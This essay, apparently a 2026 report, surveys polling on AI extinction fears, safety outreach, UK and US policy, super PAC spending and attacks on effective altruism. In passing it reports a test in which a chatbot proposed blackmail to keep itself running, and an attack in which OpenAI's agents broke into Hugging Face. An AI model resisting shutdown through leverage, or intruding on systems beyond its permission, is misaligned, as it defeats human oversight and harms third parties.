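Worry about human survival is also not always worry about superintelligence. Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote mainly about the second danger. A third of the public now finds it more worrying, which is remarkable for an idea from a few mailing lists but much less than 73%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but a person can have that worry and still be more afraid of what other people will do with AI.

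Some questions in these polls are too easy to agree with. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Hardly anyone would want a dangerous machine without one, so we learn little from the result about how dangerous people think these systems are. Questions about the pace of development are harder because slowing down means giving something up. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

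### A fear few people vote on

In the same survey that had 27% of voters expecting extinction, Jain found that only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did *not* list AI. That leaves about two in every hundred who both expected extinction and made AI a priority:

- Among voters who thought extinction likely: 2 ÷ 27 = about 7% listed AI
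- Among everyone else: 4 ÷ 73 = about 5% listed AI

Rounding could shift either figure by a point or two, but people who told the pollster that AI would probably end humanity were barely more likely than anyone else to call it a top issue. Either they did not quite mean it, or they thought nothing could be done, or the danger seemed too distant to matter as much as the price of food. All three reactions to distant risks are common, and the poll results don't show which of them applied here.

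Blue Rose Research (2026), using surveys up to late January, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but said it had gained more importance over the past year than any other. By autumn, AI was 22nd, about level with crime, according to Shor's replies online. He added that its importance had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, dismisses the January report as a Democratic Party messaging document and points out that the report's last slide identifies which arguments about AI increase support for Democrats. That is a good reason to be careful with Blue Rose's policy questions. It matters less for the change in rank, because the same firm produced both rankings and any bias in its method should affect both.

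Other worries about AI are stronger. In Shor's figures, 80% of voters thought widespread job losses at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 64% for a threat to survival. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. This finding is easier to believe because the group would presumably have preferred a different one.

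### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the network say that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI causes now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants, all but 1,500 of them American. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

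The stories about extinction slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is about 7% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top.

If such stories distracted people, concern about present harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, people's belief that AI could cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. The second experiment supported the critics most, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

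Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the threshold. They concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

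The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading five headlines. They show that a person can worry about two things at once. It is less clear that a parliament with little time for AI, or a foundation with a fixed budget, can attend to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. There is little evidence about institutions. In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. They might have given more, or given it sooner, if extinction had not been in the news, so the announcement is evidence only against a severe diversion of money away from present harms.

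Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction creates hype, the hype attracts investment, and the investment draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people worry about extinction. This fits the order of events in 2023 but works less well over a longer period, because Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, partly because they feared dangerous AI.

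### Choosing the message and buying the audience

People who want to spread the concern seem to have noticed that extinction is a weak opening. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), from Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, contains a script in four parts. It begins with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of an emerging problem. The third part covers future dangers, starting with people using AI to cause catastrophe or to gain control over others and ending with a machine that threatens people on its own, which is Yudkowsky's whole subject. The last part proposes regulations, including a "kill switch".

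How people respond to a warning also depends on who gives it. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Their warnings may still be persuasive, since people may believe a distrusted executive more readily when he criticises his own product than when he praises it. A poll about trust cannot settle this, and an experiment that gave people the same warning from an executive, a scientist and a neighbour would be more useful.

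Until recently the network's donors had mostly tried to persuade elite institutions. Since 2025 its organisations have also been paying to reach the public, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

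FLI has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme that, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of what they made in that time to be about AI's effects on society. One had previously made videos about novels. They did not all have to talk about extinction, and Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok mainly for women, covers AI mostly through its effect on work.

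View counts are a poor measure of persuasion. If each of the SciShow episode's 1.8 million views came from a different American adult, and one viewer in ten changed their mind, the episode would have persuaded 180,000 people. That is about 0.07% of American adults, too few for any national poll to detect. The real number is probably lower, since some viewers live elsewhere, some watched twice and some already agreed. Even Hank Green, who made the sponsored episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

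Chasing views can also change the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot proposed blackmail to keep itself running. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and then it reached 10 million views. The new title attracted clicks, but it may not have given people an accurate idea of the danger.

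In June 2026, after more than a year of paid videos and a bestselling book, only 6% of voters had AI among their top two issues. The public's main complaints were about things like jobs, which the network had never made its chief subject. This makes it hard to believe the critics in the industry who think the outreach has worked very well. One of them, David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology.

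### What the timing suggests

In early 2023, AI products came before the warnings, so the network deserves little direct credit for how much attention AI received. It deserves a good deal of credit for bringing the idea of extinction to the public that spring. Without the pause letter and the extinction statement, journalists would still have had Hinton's resignation and plenty of stories about fraud and cheating to report, but probably fewer headlines would have used the word "extinction".

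In 2026, public opinion changed mainly in how much importance people gave to AI. The Hugging Face attack and the warnings that followed in September, including those from Coxon and Amodei, probably had this effect only in combination. The attack gave an old and abstract warning a recent example, and the September warnings would have sounded less credible in June, before it happened. But the attack was about two months old by the autumn, when Shor saw a year's worth of change in a single week, so the timing of that rise points more to the people who spoke up in September. If no insider had connected the attack with extinction, it might have passed as one more data breach. Some of the people giving the warnings had learned from the network how to interpret such an incident.

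## Government and campaign records: influence on policy and the backlash

Governments began to act on the concern in 2023, long before AI mattered much to voters. Appointments, bills and campaign filings show who held a post and who paid, but they seldom show whose arguments persuaded officials. Judging the network's influence also means asking what officials would have done without it.

### Britain's summit

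Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement. In late May he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and in June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had just written in the Financial Times that people must slow the race to "God-like AI".

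The network supplied some of the taskforce's experts. Paul Christiano joined its advisory board alongside Yoshua Bengio, and David Krueger was one of its first research directors. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. The declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though it also covered bias and privacy.

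Sunak would probably have held an AI summit anyway. He had promised the money before the extinction statement, ChatGPT had forced governments to think about AI, and he wanted Britain to lead at something after Brexit. But a summit about jobs or economic growth would have served him just as well, so the network probably influenced the summit's subject more than the decision to hold one. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute, but renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. Ministers with no attachment to the original worry evidently found the testing useful.

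### Fellows in Congress

Few members of the US Congress can afford a specialist in AI, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, provides some of this expertise. It recruits people who know about technology, trains them in how government works, and pays them while they work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Open Philanthropy was its main early funder. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an account of Washington's quarrel over AI, describes an "avalanche of tech dollars" behind the warnings about AI, much of it from Open Philanthropy.

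A list of Horizon fellows shows who worked in which office, but not who wrote a clause or persuaded a senator to drop one. Horizon says it does not lobby and that the host offices decide what fellows work on. Still, when members of Congress ask advisers what to worry about, they hear what those advisers consider important, and Horizon's selection and training affect who the advisers are.

Without Horizon, congressional offices would have found advice about AI elsewhere. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and companies are willing to explain their own products. That advice might have dealt more with copyright or competition with China and less with losing control of AI. Horizon's influence is therefore plausible, but harder to demonstrate than that of a named official or a bill's sponsor.

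### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 is the clearest of the three cases because the network helped write the bill. Outside groups can formally sponsor legislation in California, and this bill's sponsors included the youth group Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024.

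The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After Wiener weakened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

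The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes. California would clearly have regulated AI without the network, but those other laws mostly addressed harms that people could already see. The network brought the focus on catastrophe to the vetoed bill and did much of the drafting.

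A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out the audits and the shutdown requirement. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores had co-written. The network thus got laws that mention catastrophic risk, but gave up most of the provisions that would have forced a company to stop.

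### Congress after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the attack in his press release. The Stanford Review reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act the same day. Obernolte was amending an existing proposal, so at least some of this work had begun before the attack.

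Lawmakers also wanted explanations. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get their attention, went to Washington that autumn to meet one representative. By his account, quoted by thezvi, about six members dropped in and asked things like "How much time do we have?" Soares and Yudkowsky's book had reportedly persuaded Greg Casar a year earlier, before most of them were concerned. The others seem to have come because of the summer's events, which Soares, a member of the network, was there to explain.

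A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* gives that date for one witness's testimony. Three of the five witnesses came from the AI safety world: Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios about superintelligence. A sympathetic spectator reported that the senators already understood how an AI might help to build a less controllable successor. One senator asked whether Congress should "just make RSI illegal", meaning recursive self-improvement. The spectator added that the senators' concerns did not necessarily extend to extinction, and that several worried about China.

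Some official responses did not depend on any theory of superintelligence. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. Breaking into another company's computers is a matter for the authorities whether a person or an AI does it. Without the network, there would probably still have been a hearing on cybersecurity, but with different witnesses and probably no question about self-improvement.

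### Both sides buy advertisements

In the 2026 elections, both sides spent heavily through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, launched a few months later to oppose it, supports stronger safeguards.

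Leading the Future said that its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Pledges, affiliated committees and a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors could explain the difference. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

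Anthropic's contribution is hard to trace for a similar reason. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. The condition matters legally but may have little practical effect, because if Anthropic pays for a group's research and outreach, the group can spend other donors' money on advertisements.

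| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million | Stan for the investors; HR NEWS for the Brockmans; Sledge for Amodei |
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| Spending on Alex Bores | more than $8.1 million against | about $15 million in favour | Stan |
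| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a lower total of $79 million, which covers only House and Senate seats. Either total is a lot of money for one issue, though Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

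Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First (85% against 59%), but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Party also mattered, as most of the Republicans that either side supported in close races lost in a year when the Democrats took control of Congress. Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

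The most expensive race was the June primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, 42% of their primary spending. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

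Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Rutinel's law was mainly about discrimination by automated systems, so his victory is weak evidence of concern about superintelligence. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, puts more weight on anger about data centres. Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned extinction in his victory speech in Georgia, but he was complaining about rich men who build bunkers while warning everyone else.

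Winning seats will not be enough to pass a law. A spokesman for Leading the Future noted that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which makes it much easier to block a bill than to pass one. The group's donors also cannot rely on the candidates they fund to take their side. Their network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported the kind of state regulation they oppose.

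### Effective altruism becomes a political enemy

The attack on the network began before 2026. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, then still advising Trump, blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion operation by effective altruist billionaires such as Moskovitz. The sum is not absurd if it includes everything those donors ever gave to the field. But most of that money went to work such as research and training, and people polled give other reasons for their distrust, starting with jobs.

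The administration joined the criticism of effective altruism after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) dates the first attacks by senior figures to the week of 15 September. The Defense Department posted a picture of Trump saluting with the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". An executive at the military software company Palantir compares the movement to Marxism in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), a Spanish news agency report.

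A memo then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work there, although newspapers have called it a White House memo. According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to members who worry about the suffering of farmed shrimp. The memo lists Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement and calls his family connections "The Anthropic knot".

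The claim about the pipeline has some basis, since Open Philanthropy did pay for student groups, fellowships and research centres. The claim about Amodei is weaker. He was Karnofsky's adviser and housemate, but The Standard's *Effective Altruism* credits others with founding the movement's early organisations, naming Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld for GiveWell and William MacAskill and Toby Ord for Giving What We Can. Anthropic has played down its clear connection to the movement. Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky, told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology".

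The memo presents effective altruists as people who care too much about foreigners and animals. Critics on the left dislike the movement for almost the opposite reason. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it excused them for hoarding wealth. Both complaints are about the movement's values, and neither bears on whether people can control a superintelligence. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports a third view, that the campaign is a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI.

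Effective altruists answered their critics in the press. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that some of the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He pointed out that the movement has given much more money to global health than to AI. This rebuts the claim that effective altruism is only about AI, but the movement could still have built the AI safety field with a smaller share of its money. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can said that the movement has no leader and is better off without one. A geneticist at the movement's New York conference said that without its pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously today.

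Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the Defense Department's post for satire. In response, he cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives, and notes that Alan Turing warned about machines decades before effective altruism existed.

### Was the summer's alarm planned?

When news of Coxon's resignation spread online, right-wing commentators suspected a campaign. They traced the funding of groups such as METR and kept finding effective altruists, according to DataRepublican, a blogger who later published a map of the movement's connections. The Stanford Review made the most detailed case, alleging a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown.

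Some of its facts are correct. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave organisational help to "Pacing the Frontier". Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI. Many of the people who investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, have worked for effective altruist organisations, and one is married to Paul Christiano.

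Several of the links in the Review are weaker than they look, and one is wrong. The Review says Jaan Tallinn leads FLI, but he is a co-founder and Max Tegmark is its president. It connects Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, to Sam Bankman-Fried because Hedley was a director at a charity that received $17.9 million from FTX's fund, but Hedley held that post in 2024 and 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. The Review also says the METR and Redwood investigation gave technical support to the concerns in the employees' letter. The investigators published their findings on 26 August, 29 days after the letter, so the signatories could not have relied on them.

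The Review reports that Lieu and Obernolte both took donations from Anthropic and that the company is among their largest contributors. Federal law forbids companies to give directly to candidates for Congress, so donations counted under a company's name come from its employees or from a committee they fund. The Review also describes Anthropic as the main source of money for Public First's nonprofit, which funds a super PAC. It does not mention that Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections.

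Shared donors would prove little even if every link were right, because so few people fund this field. Suppose that nine in ten AI safety nonprofits have taken money from Moskovitz, Tallinn or FLI. Three picked at random would all have done so about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), whether or not they had ever spoken to one another. The same method would link the Review's own article to Peter Thiel, who co-founded the paper in 1987 and now attacks Yudkowsky, but that link would not be evidence that Thiel had ordered the article.

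The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence of planning. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. He posted it from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people, including Encode's lawyer and Kokotajlo, reposted it within 15 minutes. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, adds that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. Coxon evidently prepared his publicity, probably with help, as people who resign in protest often do.

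That falls well short of a plan covering the whole summer. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack that started these events, and nobody has produced evidence that effective altruists arranged it. The employees' letter was necessarily coordinated, and its organisers disclosed who had helped. Proving that someone directed the events would take something like a message from a funder telling METR what to conclude, or a draft of Amodei's essay that Coxon had seen before he resigned. The Review offers neither, and it concedes that the proposals "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk".

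DataRepublican instead tries to supply a motive, claiming that effective altruists will do almost anything to stop AI because they calculate that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else. Some longtermist arguments do have that form. But Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute's staff rejected that reasoning in 2011, and most people who campaign on AI today think the chance of extinction is far from tiny. DataRepublican's other objection, that nobody can calculate the value of the far future, is stronger, though people who reject those calculations can still worry about AI because they don't want to die.

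### Fear as a business strategy

Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that protect them from competitors instead of protecting the public. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Earlier that year he had called loss of control a legitimate worry but said that people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence. In August 2026 he objected to a proposed body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences.

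If a testing rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion loses 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $50 million loses 40%. The large company might therefore welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* argues that Amodei's proposals would shut out smaller rivals in this way and create an "AI cartel". Wilcox says Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. He adds that it keeps its models private and has cast suspicion on companies that let anyone download theirs.

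Legislators can avoid the problem by exempting small companies, as California's SB 1047 did with its $100 million threshold. The biggest developers' reaction to that bill is also some of the best evidence against the charge. If rules about catastrophe favored large companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have supported the bill, but they fought it. Two years later, OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to the super PAC that opposes such rules. The theory therefore does not fit the industry as a whole, though it might still fit Anthropic.

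In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey to argue that researchers with no stake in a big company are just as worried. He also points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The record supports both points. Legg and Altman, for example, had written about the danger before founding their companies.

This is good evidence that the leaders were sincere, but a sincere person can still prefer the rule that suits his company. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, objects to letting the people who build AI decide how the public governs it, whatever they believe, so his version of the charge doesn't depend on anyone lying. Shapira's links for that autumn include a report that the biggest AI companies had promised at the White House to police themselves, which is much closer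 to what Stoller feared than SB 1047 was.

Companies that support regulation deserve the most suspicion when a rule would cost them little and their rivals a great deal. Opponents of regulation have interests too. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies that strict rules might slow down, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.
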